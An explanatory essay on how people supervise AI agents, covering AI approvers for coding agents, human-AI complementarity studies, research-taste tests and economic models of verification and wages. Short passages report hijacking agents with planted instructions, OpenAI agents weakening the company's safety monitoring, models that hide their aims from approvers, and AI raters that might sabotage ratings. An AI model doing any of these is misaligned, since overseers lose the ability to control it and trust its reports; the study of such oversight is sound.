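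Reviewing the finished work also takes up more of the job. The Nuro engineer once started an agent at 10 p.m. that ran until 5 a.m. and left him three sets of code changes to review in the morning. Anthropic says Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default. At business customers that adopted auto mode, its users submit about 25% more code changes, which presumably also need review.

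Auto mode also encourages Claude to keep working without asking clarifying questions, so the rules the clerk sets at the start matter more. If the agent picks the wrong one of two addresses, the approver has no reason to block the action.

Some programmers would rather rely on fixed limits than on a model's judgement. Simon Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, said after auto mode's release that he trusts a sandbox much more because it restricts files and internet connections in the same way every time. OpenAI partly agrees. Trębacz and colleagues don't expect AI approvers ever to offer firm guarantees, and they use theirs on top of a sandbox. But fixed limits can't distinguish a wanted email from an unwanted one, so somebody still has to judge whatever the agent needs to do outside those limits.

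### Better agents leave less to catch

An approver matters less when the agent rarely tries anything harmful. The table gives the share of bad outcomes in OpenAI's tests of computer-use agents. OpenAI selected the tasks because agents are prone to misbehave on them, so the rates are much higher than in ordinary use.

| Agent | No approver | With Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 22.0% | 4.3% |
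| Claude Opus 5 | 11.5% | not tested |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.5% | not tested |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.4% | 1.8% |

Auto-review prevented about 80% of GPT-5.6 Sol's bad outcomes but only a quarter of GPT-6 Astra's. Astra still did better without an approver than Sol did with one. OpenAI designed this test and ran it on its own and competitors' models. The ranking of companies therefore deserves some caution, but the comparison between OpenAI's two models is more convincing.

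An evaluation that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs shows the same pattern. None of 720 attempts to hijack Claude models with planted instructions succeeded when auto mode was on. Only 0.09% succeeded on average with every check off, so auto mode could make little difference. Attempts against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded more often, at 19% without Auto-review and 5.8% with it.

Good average behaviour doesn't rule out rare but serious failures. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that some of its own agents had weakened the company's safety monitoring. Trębacz and colleagues also warn that Auto-review does not protect against a model that deliberately hides its aims, and that guarding against one requires other kinds of monitoring.

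An approver's refusals also become less reliable as agents make fewer mistakes. Suppose an approver catches 83% of dangerous actions and wrongly refuses 0.4% of harmless ones, as auto mode did in March. If 100 of 10,000 actions are dangerous, it correctly refuses 83 and wrongly refuses about 40. If only 10 are dangerous, it correctly refuses about 8 and still wrongly refuses about 40.

A wrong refusal usually does little harm, because the agent tries another way. But if the approver passed its doubts to a person, about five in six of the questions would be about harmless actions. In Yan's study, 7 of the 10 questions were about actions that did go too far, and people still approved nearly half of those.

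## When a human check still improves the result

Yan's study and Anthropic's test both counted the bad actions that people let through. Reviewers also make the opposite mistake and overrule an AI system that was right. A human check improves the result only if the person corrects more of the AI's errors than they introduce:

change in correct results = (AI errors × share the person corrects) − (correct AI results × share the person spoils)

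Complementarity means that a person and an AI system together do better than either alone. If the AI is more accurate than the person, a positive number in this formula is enough to show complementarity. If the person is more accurate, the pair also has to beat the person working alone.

Suppose an AI system handles 1,000 cases and gets 900 right. A reviewer checks them all, corrects half of the 100 errors and wrongly changes 4% of the correct results. That makes 50 corrections and 36 new errors, so 14 more cases end up right. If a better system gets 980 right and the reviewer's rates stay the same, the reviewer corrects 10 errors and introduces about 39, so the check makes the overall result worse.

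A signal that shows which cases to check, such as the AI's own confidence, helps in both situations. In the last row of the table, the reviewer sees only 100 flagged cases, which contain 60% of the errors.

| | AI gets 900 right | AI gets 980 right |
|---|---|---|
| Person checks all 1,000 | 50 − 36 = 14 more right | 10 − 39 = 29 fewer right |
| Person checks 100 flagged cases | 30 − 2 = 28 more right | 6 − 4 = 2 more right |

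Reviewing only the cases the signal flags doubles the gain for the weaker system with a tenth of the work, and turns a loss into a tiny gain for the better one. Even this is optimistic, because flagged cases tend to be hard, so a reviewer probably corrects fewer errors and spoils more right answers.

The formula also counts all mistakes equally, but in an accounts department some do more harm than others. A clerk who doubts an account number can retype it or phone the supplier. If the clerk retypes 39 correct numbers, 39 suppliers don't get paid. Phoning about those 39 instead takes a little over three hours at five minutes a call, and the check still catches 10 payments that would have gone to the wrong account. A reviewer who is less accurate than the AI can therefore be worth having, as long as they ask about a doubtful item before changing it.

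### Experiments with older systems

In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues published a meta-analysis of 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023 on people working with AI. According to a summary by Recchia and colleagues, the pair did worse on average than the better partner alone. The pair beat both partners when the person was the stronger one, but usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger. Working together also tended to reduce performance on decisions and improve it on creating content.

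Accepting or refusing an agent's work is a decision, and AI is now the stronger partner on many more tasks than it was in 2023, so both findings count against human checks. But the experiments are a poor guide to the size of the effect. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, note that most of them used simple classifiers that predate today's leading language models. The results also varied widely, and 97.7% of that variation came from real differences between the experiments rather than chance, so the average is a weak basis for predicting the effect on any particular job. Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall effect in either direction in the experiments from 2022 and 2023 alone.

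Results depended on whether the human or the AI was the stronger partner. This finding is the most likely to carry over, because the formula predicts it. A reviewer who is wrong more often than the AI will usually introduce more errors than they remove, unless they know when to leave its answer alone.

### Sending people only the doubtful cases

Researchers at Google DeepMind tried to supply that knowledge in *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers et al., 2025). They collected 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models and had both an AI system and online workers judge whether each sentence was accurate. The AI searched the web and judged each sentence 50 times. Its answer was its most common verdict, and its confidence was the share of runs that agreed with that verdict. The human verdict was the majority vote of about five people.

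They then accepted the AI's verdict whenever its confidence was above 62% and used the people's verdict otherwise. This sent 280 sentences to people, about 146 in every 1,000. On those sentences, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%, although the AI was more accurate overall.

| Who decides | Correct verdicts per 1,000 sentences |
|---|---|
| People alone | 806 |
| AI alone | 877 |
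| AI, with the 146 doubtful sentences going to people | 893 |
| The same, with people shown evidence the AI found | 913 |

Jain and colleagues picked the 62% cut-off because it was among those that scored best on these same sentences, which slightly inflates the result. But a range of other cut-offs also beat the AI alone, so the finding doesn't depend on that choice.

Few companies would put five reviewers on one case. Single reviewers were right about 69% of the time on the doubtful sentences, which would reduce the net gain from 16 corrections per 1,000 sentences to about a dozen. In the later rounds of the study, each judgement took around four minutes, so one reviewer would need about ten hours for the 146 sentences, or some 50 minutes for each error removed. Spending that long makes sense for a wrong bank account number but is hard to justify for a wrong postcode.

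In May 2026, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, again including Jain, found almost no gain from combining human and AI answers on a wider range of tasks. For *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, they gave questions on science, long texts, factual research and detecting deception to GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, and to more than 420 online workers. On the 952 test questions, the model was right 68.9% of the time and the workers' majority answer 49.9%. The best way of combining them reached 69.3%, about four more correct answers than the model alone, which could easily be chance.

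People were right where the model was wrong on only 8.9% of the questions. Out of 1,000 questions, always following the people would fix 89 of the model's errors and add 279 new ones. A perfect signal for when to follow the people would pick out exactly those 89 questions and raise the score to 77.8%. Xu and colleagues used the stated confidence of the model and of the people as signals, and gained 4 of the possible 89.

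One problem was that people and the model tended to fail on the same questions. If their errors had been unrelated, people would have correctly answered about 155 of the 311 questions the model got wrong, instead of 89. The model's confidence was also a poor guide, since it was about as high for many wrong answers as for right ones. On the deception questions, it was no better than chance at indicating whether an answer was right.

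But even a good confidence score might not have helped, because on the questions where the model was least confident, people scored 28.4% and the model scored 37.7%. In the fact-checking study, by contrast, people beat the AI by almost 11 points on the cases where its confidence was low. An ordinary person with a web browser can often check whether a sentence is true, but few can answer a graduate-level physics question. A signal for human review has to identify cases where the person is likely to do better than the AI, and the AI's confidence alone doesn't show that.

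Xu and colleagues did find signs that people and AI notice different things. In a set of conversations where an AI might have a hidden aim, people recognised attempts at manipulation and the model recognised technical threats. People scored 83.3% on that set and the model 81.7%. A signal based on the kind of danger might work better there than one based on confidence, but the study didn't test one. Specialists would presumably have done better on the science questions than the online workers in the study.

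### What to show the reviewer

Jain and colleagues also tested nine kinds of help on the doubtful sentences, each with about 70 people. The table shows how accurate individual reviewers were when the AI's verdict was right and when it was wrong. Reviewers who received evidence saw the AI's search results and the quotations it had selected, but not its reasoning or verdict.

| What reviewers saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
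|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 86% | worse than with no help |

The full display helped most when the AI was right and did the most damage when it was wrong, so it brought no clear overall gain. This is over-reliance. In the formula, a reviewer who always copies the AI neither introduces nor corrects errors, so the company pays for a check that changes no results. Evidence alone was the only kind of help that clearly improved overall accuracy.

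Xu and colleagues found something similar when they showed people the model's two most likely answers, with a short explanation of each. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points on questions the model had answered correctly. It rose by 5.3 points on questions the model had answered incorrectly, though that gain could be due to chance. People also tended to choose the first suggestion even when the second was right.

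A common suggestion for preventing this is to have the AI argue both sides, but the results are mixed. Recchia and colleagues had GPT-4 argue for both possible answers before people questioned it. This made people more accurate when the model was wrong but gave no overall advantage. In the DeepMind study, people who saw a case for "accurate" beside a case for "inaccurate" did about as well as people with no help, and they may have ignored both.

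The benefit of evidence didn't last either. As the online workers gained practice, their unaided accuracy on all the sentences rose from 75.1% to 82.7%. By then, evidence no longer helped them, and a display with the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate. Practice probably explains some of the rise from 893 to 913 correct verdicts, because the people who saw evidence judged later, and some of them had taken part before. By the last round, the combination with unaided reviewers had reached 903 correct verdicts.

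The clerk would thus do better with a screen that shows the invoice next to the new record and leaves the clerk to compare them. If the agent added a green tick, the clerk would be more likely to skip the comparison.

### Choosing what is worth doing

People who supervise agents check facts, such as whether a sentence is accurate or a bank account belongs to the supplier. They also decide which work is worth doing, and nobody can look up the answer to that. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models could make this kind of choice in AI safety research.

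Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 research proposals in response to 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals in which a researcher was strongly confident and had scored one at least two points higher than the other on a five-point scale. Each AI model had to pick the proposal the researcher preferred.

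Claude Fable 5 scored highest, at 60%, while Baig and colleagues estimate that experienced researchers would match the preferences 77% of the time. The other models were statistically indistinguishable from guessing, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the leaders on general tests of agents. With only 92 pairs, the margin of error is around ten points for each model, so the ranking means little. But models that are much better at most other things have shown no clear progress on this test.

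The 77% figure overstates how reliable researchers usually are. Before discussion, they agreed with one another only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Agreement reached 68% for judgements that researchers had discussed and felt strongly about, and 77% only after Baig and colleagues dropped the close calls. In the online discussion of *TASTE*, a co-author accepted that a fairer conclusion might be that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have talked. The models had no chance to discuss their judgements. The test also measures agreement with researchers' preferences, and a proposal that researchers like can still produce no useful results.

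Some of the models' failure comes from favouring the proposal that answers the question more directly, although their instructions told them not to focus on that. This happened in the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the other 74 pairs, which implies that it got only about 4 of these 18 right. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, scores on the 18 pairs rose by 17 points. Developers can probably train away this habit, so part of the human lead may be temporary.

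Other tests suggest that models are better at planning research than at choosing what to study. In *TasteVal* (2026), the best model beat human experts at designing experiments for a problem someone else had chosen. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found that the newest models design better studies than those a leading political scientist has published, but mostly fail to pick better questions.

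*IdeaTaste* (2026) compares more than 90,000 AI-written research proposals with the papers later published in the same fields in 2026. The models took up a field's tasks and methods but rarely proposed the specific approaches its researchers pursued. They may plan well only after somebody else has narrowed the problem. Expert reviewers, who didn't know which proposals came from AI, found the AI proposals closest to the human papers in presentation and furthest behind in expected success. A supervisor who skims proposals for writing quality would miss most of that difference.

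### What a person adds

A person checking an AI's work can catch some errors the AI misses, because the two make different mistakes. The person may also know what somebody wants, or can take responsibility for the result. As models improve, the first of these benefits shrinks fastest.

If a successor to GPT-5-mini gets 900 of Xu's 1,000 questions right, and people still know the answer to 29% of the ones it gets wrong, people could improve the result on 29 questions, down from 89. A signal would have to identify those 29 among the 1,000. Recchia and colleagues reached a similar view by reanalysing an older experiment, in which people who talked with a language model had outperformed both the model and people working alone. On factual questions, participants who went beyond a single exchange were less likely to be right, perhaps partly because they kept asking when the question was hard. The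 gain may have come from people answering when they knew and trusting the model when they didn't, which works only while people know things the model doesn't.

Independent human judgement might still be a useful safeguard even when people are less accurate on average. Xu and colleagues warn that AI checkers may share blind spots with the systems they check, and Jain and colleagues add that a future AI rater might sabotage its ratings on purpose. A person is unlikely to fail in the same way for the same reason. So far, though, people have added little protection, since Anthropic's 1,053 testers refused only 5% of the dangerous commands that auto mode missed.

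People's advantage in knowing what they want shrinks more slowly. Jain and colleagues argue that people are by definition more accurate about human preferences, and that AI is unlikely to work out what people want in completely new situations without asking them. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), a blogger who follows AI closely, wrote that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted. That is one reviewer's impression, and other new models may do better. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models, including those two, on real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the standard the institute sets for its employees.

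A company can also give the agent some of this knowledge. If the clerk knows that a supplier changed banks after a dispute between its owners, the clerk can write that down for the agent to use. Models that ask better questions will collect more of this knowledge. The clerk still has to settle cases nobody has anticipated, such as whether to pay a supplier while its owners are in court over the account. This requires a short conversation before the payment run and very little checking afterwards.

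Someone has to answer for the agent's mistakes, however accurate the model is. When supplier 140 goes unpaid, somebody at the company has to look into it, admit the mistake, pay the money and perhaps explain the decision to an auditor, and some laws require a person in that position. But a better model can leave that person with less influence over the result. A clerk who can't improve on an agent that gets 980 of 1,000 records right is still responsible for the 20 it gets wrong. To answer for them fairly, the clerk needs a way to trace each change and the authority to stop the agent, even if the clerk almost never finds an error by reading the records.

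## How economists model supervision as human work

Companies will pay people to supervise agents only while their supervision is worth more than it costs. Some researchers expect supervision to become people's main work, because agents will make almost all other work cheap. Others expect machines to learn to supervise too, at a lower cost than people.

### Operating the machine

The best-known forecast that people will mostly control AI comes from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they predict that a growing percentage of jobs and tasks will consist of controlling AI. They compare this to the change from the manual labour that made up most jobs before the Industrial Revolution to today's factory work, in which people monitor assembly lines, program robots, check quality and deal with breakdowns,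 alongside the tasks that machines still can't do. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect people to spend more time specifying tasks, because saying exactly what you want takes a lot of effort, as anyone who has outsourced a project knows.

They don't expect people to approve every action. In their view, that either leads the person to approve actions without really checking them or loses out to a less safe competitor. By control they mean audits, monitoring, limits on access and automatic stops. But machines can do much of this work. Their list of controls includes language models that evaluate proposed actions, and simple, reliable AI systems that oversee more capable ones. AI control could therefore grow enormously without employing many people.

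Narayanan developed the idea in a keynote at a machine-learning conference in July, *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026). He divided software engineering into deciding what to build, writing the code, and delivering it, which includes testing, maintenance and understanding the code well enough to take responsibility for it. Writing the code was only about a third of the work even before agents. If agents did that third instantly, a nine-day project would still take six days, and each engineer would finish 50% more projects, far less than the tenfold gain some people expect. He compares future knowledge workers to crane operators, who stay in control while the machine does the lifting. He also points out that cash machines made bank branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more branches and employed more tellers.

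This argument assumes that agents don't shorten the other six days. Narayanan thinks deciding and delivering may even be growing. But Claude Code already makes some planning decisions, and AI approvers now do some of the checking. If agents also halved those six days, the project would take three days, and the company would need three times as many projects to keep its engineers busy.

### Prediction and judgement

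*Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2018) gives an economic reason why better machines could make people more valuable. It treats AI as better prediction and defines judgement as working out what each possible outcome would be worth. A machine can predict that a payment has a 1% chance of going to a fraudster, but somebody still has to decide how bad that would be, and how bad it would be to keep an honest supplier waiting.

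Suppose the clerk has to pay $10,000 to each of 100 suppliers whose bank accounts have changed, and one of the new accounts is fraudulent. Paying immediately loses an average of $100 per payment. Holding a payment until someone has confirmed the account costs between $2 and $50, depending on how badly the supplier needs the money. Since even the most expensive delay costs less than $100, the clerk should hold every payment, regardless of what each delay would cost.

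Then the company gets a better prediction system, which estimates that 95 of the accounts each have a 0.1% chance of being fraudulent and the other five each have an 18% chance. For the 95, paying at once now loses $10 on average. The clerk should pay the suppliers for whom a delay would cost more than $10 and hold the rest. The clerk's knowledge of the suppliers, which made no difference before, now determines most of the payments.

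If the system became perfect, that knowledge would be useless again, since the clerk would pay every honest supplier at once. Agrawal and colleagues find that prediction and judgement raise each other's value only as long as judgement isn't too difficult. *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, another paper they published that year, shows that better prediction makes some kinds of judgement more valuable and others less, and that people will leave some decisions to machines even when human input would have improved them.

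People tend to quote the optimistic half of this work. Even in the university's popular summary, *AI advances to put greater value on human judgment* (2017), the three economists expected companies to need human judgement "especially in the near term". In *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind* (2025), they model AI tools that replace people's skill at carrying out work and may also complement their judgement, depending on the tool.

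### Cheap to do, expensive to check

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that agents will take over much of this judgement too, and that the scarce resource will be people's ability to check the results. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do nearly any work a person can. Their model compares two costs for every task:

cost to automate = complexity of the task / (computing power × available knowledge)

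cost to verify = checker's wage × time until the truth comes out / checker's experience

The cost to automate keeps falling as computing power and knowledge grow, but the cost to verify depends on people, who don't improve as quickly. It takes milliseconds to learn that a program won't compile, and years to learn how an investment in a startup turned out. This delay matters even if the checker spends only an hour reading, because the checker remains responsible until the result is known. Experience helps because an expert can often tell early how something will turn out, but experts also cost more. If a checker with twice the experience works twice as fast but earns three times as much, each check costs 50% more.

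A task is worth automating when an agent costs less than a person. A check is affordable when it costs less than the company's verification budget, the most the company will pay to know that the work is right. These two tests sort all work into four zones. The number of tasks in each zone is invented for illustration.

| Zone | Agent cheaper than a person? | Check affordable? | Tasks out of 100 |
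|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Industrial Zone | Yes | Yes | 40 |
| Runaway Risk Zone | Yes | No | 30 |
| Human Artisan Zone | No | Yes | 10 |
| Pure Tacit Zone | No | No | 20 |

In this example, agents can cheaply do 70 tasks and people can afford to check 50. Catalini and colleagues call the difference of 20 the measurability gap. The verifiable share is the 40 tasks that agents can do cheaply and people can afford to check. The gap can be misleading, as they acknowledge, because the 50 checkable tasks include 10 that agents can't do cheaply. The relevant figure for safety is the 30 tasks that agents can do cheaply but nobody can afford to check.

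Most of the clerk's 200 supplier records belong in the Safe Industrial Zone. Typing them takes about 17 hours, or $500 at $30 an hour, and an agent probably costs much less. Comparing every record with its invoice takes nearly seven hours, or about $200, and reveals a wrong digit the same day. If the company will spend only $50 on checking, the job moves to the Runaway Risk Zone. Records copied from forged invoices are in that zone even with a $200 budget, because they match their invoices, unless the company also pays for phone calls.

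Long research tasks can fall into either zone. If an agent spends a week on a mathematical proof, the result is easy to verify because a proof-checking program can go through it line by line, even if nobody can follow the argument. If the agent spends the week recommending which project a drug company should fund for the next three years, the recommendation is easy to produce, but nobody will know for years whether it was good advice. An expert's opinion in the meantime may not help much, since even the researchers in *TASTE* often disagreed about which proposals were promising. The recommendation will probably look convincing too, and Catalini and colleagues warn that such work is easy to fake.

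The cost formula is at best a rough guide. Waiting three years for a result doesn't cost three years of an expert's salary, because the expert does other work in the meantime. Catalini and colleagues use the wait to represent the risk that someone bears.

They also expect the need for human supervision to grow as agents improve. In their model, agents drift away from what people want unless people keep correcting them, and the match between the two settles at:

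match = supervision time / (supervision time + drift rate × measurability gap)

A match of 1 means agents do exactly what people want. If the gap doubles, people have to supervise for twice as long to maintain the same match. The formula is an assumption about how drift works, and developers can lower the drift rate with better training.

### Why a company might not check

Companies may use agents in the Runaway Risk Zone because other people bear much of the harm. Suppose the $200 check on the supplier records prevents one wrong payment in every two runs. Each wrong payment does $1,000 of harm, $100 to the company in staff time and $900 to a supplier that then can't pay its own bills. The check prevents $500 of harm per run, so it is worth doing, but it saves the company only $50. A company that considers only its own costs won't check. It would if a liability rule made it pay the full $1,000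 for each wrong payment.

Competition makes this worse, according to Catalini and colleagues. Customers often can't tell checked work from unchecked work, so a careful firm struggles to charge more and loses business to a cheaper one.

Narayanan and Kapoor are more optimistic and expect market forces to do the most to keep people in control, because poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business. The two arguments apply to different errors, since a company usually checks for mistakes that hurt its own business but may ignore those that hurt others instead. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this when they discuss industries such as mining and meatpacking, where companies competed by neglecting safety until regulation made them bear the cost.

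Catalini and colleagues cite as a warning the property company Zillow, whose pricing algorithm overvalued the houses it was buying in 2021. The case is a good example of a mistake discovered late, but not of a company passing the cost to others, because Zillow took the loss itself.

### When AI checks AI

An AI checker would make verification much cheaper, but Catalini and colleagues think it would mostly produce false confidence. The agent and the checker learned from similar data in similar ways, so they tend to miss the same errors. Suppose an agent makes 100 errors. The company tests its AI checker on errors that staff have planted, finds that it catches 90%, and expects 10 of the agent's errors to remain. But the checker catches only half of the agent's real errors because it shares some of the agent's blind spots, so 50 remain after the company has stopped looking for them.

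Catalini and colleagues assume this effect is large but don't measure it. Even with this effect, the AI checker is the better choice if a person would have caught only 40 of the 100 errors. In Anthropic's test, auto mode caught far more dangerous commands than people did, and people seemed to share some of its blind spots.

Catalini and colleagues also describe the Codifier's Curse, a process that could put human checkers out of work. Whenever an expert corrects an agent, the correction can become training data that makes the agent better at the task. Experts who refuse to give corrections lose the work to those who agree to, so experts get paid for the knowledge that later replaces them. Automation also removes the routine work through which beginners used to become experts.

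So they expect companies to have people who decide what is wanted, agents that do the work, and a shrinking group of experts who check the results and accept responsibility for them. They think large rewards will go to firms that can insure an agent's work. The experts' role is narrower than the one Narayanan and Kapoor predict, and far fewer people could fill it.

### Who handles the hard cases

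*Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) examines how agents would rearrange the people in a company. It starts from an older economic model in which everyone works on problems of varying difficulty and can solve those within their knowledge. Workers who get stuck ask someone who knows more, whom the paper calls a solver. Helping takes up the solver's time, so companies give their most knowledgeable people only the problems that others can't solve.

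They then add AI agents that all have the same level of knowledge, and assume that computing power is plentiful compared with human time. The effect depends on whether the agents know about as much as the workers or as much as the solvers. An invented accounts department illustrates the difference. Before it has agents, two clerks do the routine work, and an accountant and a finance director help them.

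| Person | Cases they can handle | With basic agents, which can handle 60% | With advanced agents, which can handle 92% |
|---|---|---|---|
| New clerk | 50% | Gets help from the experienced clerk | Gets help from an agent |
| Experienced clerk | 70% | Moves from routine cases to helping the new clerk | Gets help from an agent |
| Accountant | 90% | Handles cases the agents can't | Moves to routine cases |
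| Finance director | 98% | Handles cases the agents can't | Handles cases the agents can't |

Basic agents move people from routine work towards solving hard problems. The most knowledgeable people gain because they can apply what they know to a great deal of cheap work. The new clerk loses because agents compete for the same work and the person who now helps the clerk knows less than the accountant who used to.

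Advanced agents instead move people out of problem-solving and into routine work. The new clerk gains from cheap expert help, and the finance director gains because agents handle the routine cases. The accountant, whose knowledge the agents match, seems most likely to lose.

Ide and Talamàs also consider AI that can only advise people and can't work by itself, whether for technical or legal reasons. Such AI tends to benefit the least knowledgeable people most, because it helps them without competing for their work, but the economy produces less than it would with autonomous agents. A law that restricted agents to giving advice would therefore tend to reduce inequality but also lower output.

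Better agents could greatly reduce the need for solvers. Suppose a solver takes ten minutes per hard case. If the agents can't handle 40% of cases, one solver can keep up with 15 cases an hour. If that share falls to 8%, one solver can keep up with 75. The company would then need five times as many cases to give its solvers as much work as before.

That calculation covers only the problems that agents pass on. In the model, anyone who can't solve a problem knows it and can ask for help, but real agents often hand in wrong answers as if they were right. In SWE-chat, users objected to the agent's work far more often than the agent asked them for help. The model leaves out the work of searching for hidden mistakes, which remains even when the agent knows more than the person checking it.

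There is some evidence for both halves of the argument. Ide and Talamàs cite a 2022 survey in which mergers lawyers said that AI had taken over routine document review and left junior lawyers more time for clients and legal analysis. Ide and Talamàs expect this effect from basic agents. They also cite experiments in which AI assistants helped the least skilled people most, which fits their argument about AI that only advises. But Margondai and colleagues, who support moving people towards specification and verification, find that the shift is visible in experiments and barely visible in labour market data.

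### The wage ceiling

Restrepo (2025), a Yale economist who sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, assumes in *We Won't be Missed* that AI will eventually be able to do every kind of work, given enough computing power. On that assumption, AI could eventually do supervision too.

Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, which doesn't have to. His examples of bottleneck work include energy production, logistics and decision-making, while hospitality and the arts are probably supplementary. Supervising agents looks like a bottleneck. A company can run more agents by buying more computing power, but people's working hours are limited. If every job needed a human check, economic growth would be limited by how much people could check. He concludes that all bottleneck work will eventually be automated because the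 economic gains are so large.

When computers can do a job as well as a person, the person earns no more than it would cost to have computers do it. For example, if an AI checker is exactly as good as a person and costs $2 for the amount of checking a person does in an hour, an employer has no reason to pay a person more than $2 for that hour. It will pay more, say $40, only where a law, a customer or its liability for mistakes requires a person.

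The ceiling is higher if the person is better than the machine:

highest hourly wage = hourly cost of the AI checker + hourly value of the errors only the person catches + hourly value to customers of having a person check

| Situation | Highest hourly wage |
|---|---|
| The AI checker costs $2 and is as good as the person | $2 |
| The AI checker's cost falls to $0.20 | $0.20 |
| The AI checker costs $2, and the person catches one more $200 error in an eight-hour day | $27 |
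| The AI checker costs $2, and the person catches two more $200 errors in an eight-hour day | $52 |
| The AI checker costs $2, and customers pay $40 an hour extra for a human check | $42 |

If a checker catches one extra error a day, nobody who can earn $40 elsewhere will take the job, but if they catch two, the employer can afford to pay $40. Small differences in accuracy can therefore determine whether a company employs people to check, especially where mistakes are expensive.

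If the law requires a person to do the supervising, the employer can't choose a machine instead, so the wage depends on how many qualified people are available. But the law may not create many hours of work. If it requires only a signature on each batch of payments, one person can sign for a large company in a few minutes a day.

Restrepo expects people to move to the work that is most expensive for computers to replicate, so the clerk may earn more than $2 an hour. If it costs $45 an hour to replace the clerk in calming down angry suppliers, the clerk can earn up to $45 for that. Restrepo also shows that in his model total wages never fall below their level before AGI, though some people can still lose. Any group of workers could leave, produce things the old way without AI, and earn what they used to earn, so employers have to match that on average.

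The economy meanwhile grows with computing power, and wages don't keep up. Workers' share of total income falls towards zero, and most income goes to the owners of the computers. This describes the very long run. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs at least 10^15 operations a second and that all the world's computers together manage about 10^21. By those figures, eight billion brains have thousands of times the capacity of the computers. The computer estimate uses 2023 figures and must now be too low, but the gap is large.

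The transition to automation may be rough for workers. If computing power is the limit, companies automate gradually and workers have time to change jobs. If AI's abilities are the limit, people who do the last tasks that machines can't do may earn a large premium, because other work depends on them. Their pay then drops suddenly when machines can do those tasks. Supervisors' wages could rise for years before such a drop.

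Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), researchers at MIT and the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, reply to Restrepo in *Discussion*. They object that automation can be possible long before it is worth paying for, and cite a study of computer-vision tasks in which people would remain cheaper for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year.

The same could be true of checking, because a thorough check may mean doing the job again. Simular's agent cost $15.70 for each long office task in OSWorld 2.0, while a person who spends 27 minutes checking such a task at $40 an hour costs $18. A company would save only $2.30 per task by having a second agent redo the job, and Simular's agent would make a poor checker because it completed only 28% of the tasks. But if the price halved every year, the second run would cost about $4 after two years.

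Thompson and colleagues also doubt that workers would gain as a group. Restrepo compares full automation with no automation, but today's workers already benefit from partial automation and could lose if it went further. Wages have tended to fall when machines took over the most expert part of a job. If the owners of AI also gain great political power, they may not pay workers what their work is worth.

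### Whether checking stays expensive for machines

Catalini and colleagues respond to Restrepo's paper by arguing that the economy will still need human work. They disagree with Restrepo mainly about whether computing power can replace people in verification. Restrepo assumes that a finite amount of it can do any work, including verification. Catalini and colleagues assume that reliable verification takes human time and experience, and that machine checks only look like a substitute.

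Swapping the models' assumptions about verification would nearly swap their conclusions. If machines can verify work reliably and cheaply, the measurability gap closes and the people who check work lose their advantage. If machines can never verify it, supervision becomes a permanent bottleneck, and in Restrepo's model the value of such work rises without limit as the economy grows.

Slow feedback favours people less than Catalini and colleagues suggest, because a machine also has to wait three years to find out whether a research project was a good idea. People have an advantage only if their experience lets them guess better in the meantime. *TASTE* suggests that it does, but the study didn't test whether the researchers' favourites turned out well.

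An AI checker can share blind spots with the agent it checks, which is a better reason to keep people involved. But companies can also address this by buying the checker from a different developer, or by using ordinary software, such as a program that compares each account number with the bank's records. People also know what they want, but they can tell a machine quickly, so this may require only a few minutes of human work per job.

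Checking consists of many tasks, and machines are already good at some of them. In the Google DeepMind study, AI alone checked facts more accurately than people alone. Restrepo's assumption already looks close to true for facts and obvious dangers, but Catalini and colleagues have the better case, at least for now, on choices that take years to prove right or wrong. Most of the hours people spend checking agents today probably go to facts, such as whether a record matches its invoice. Supervision may therefore remain valuable without becoming most people's main work.

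Rising pay for experienced checkers wouldn't settle the argument, because both views predict it. Restrepo expects a temporary premium, and Catalini and colleagues expect a scarcity of experts. A better test would be to study companies that have an AI checker as accurate as their staff and no legal duty to use people. If those companies keep paying people to check, a human check must be worth something that accuracy tests don't measure.

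## How people learn to supervise when agents do the beginners' work

Catalini and colleagues give two reasons why experienced checkers may become scarce. In what they call the Missing Junior Loop, companies give agents the routine work that beginners used to learn from. In the Codifier's Curse, experts teach agents to work without them each time they correct an agent's work.

### Expertise that has to be topped up

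In their model, expertise is a stock that shrinks unless people keep adding to it:

yearly change in expertise = learning rate × (study time)^γ × (practice time)^(1 − γ) − loss rate × existing expertise

Practice time is the hours spent on real work plus a fraction of the hours spent on simulated work. The fraction depends on how realistic the simulation is. The parameter γ lies between 0 and 1 and is larger for jobs that people learn mainly by studying. Catalini and colleagues give theoretical physics as an example of a job with a high γ and entrepreneurship as one with a low γ.

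The table shows how much expertise beginners would still gain if they studied as much as before but practised less. The two values of γ are invented.

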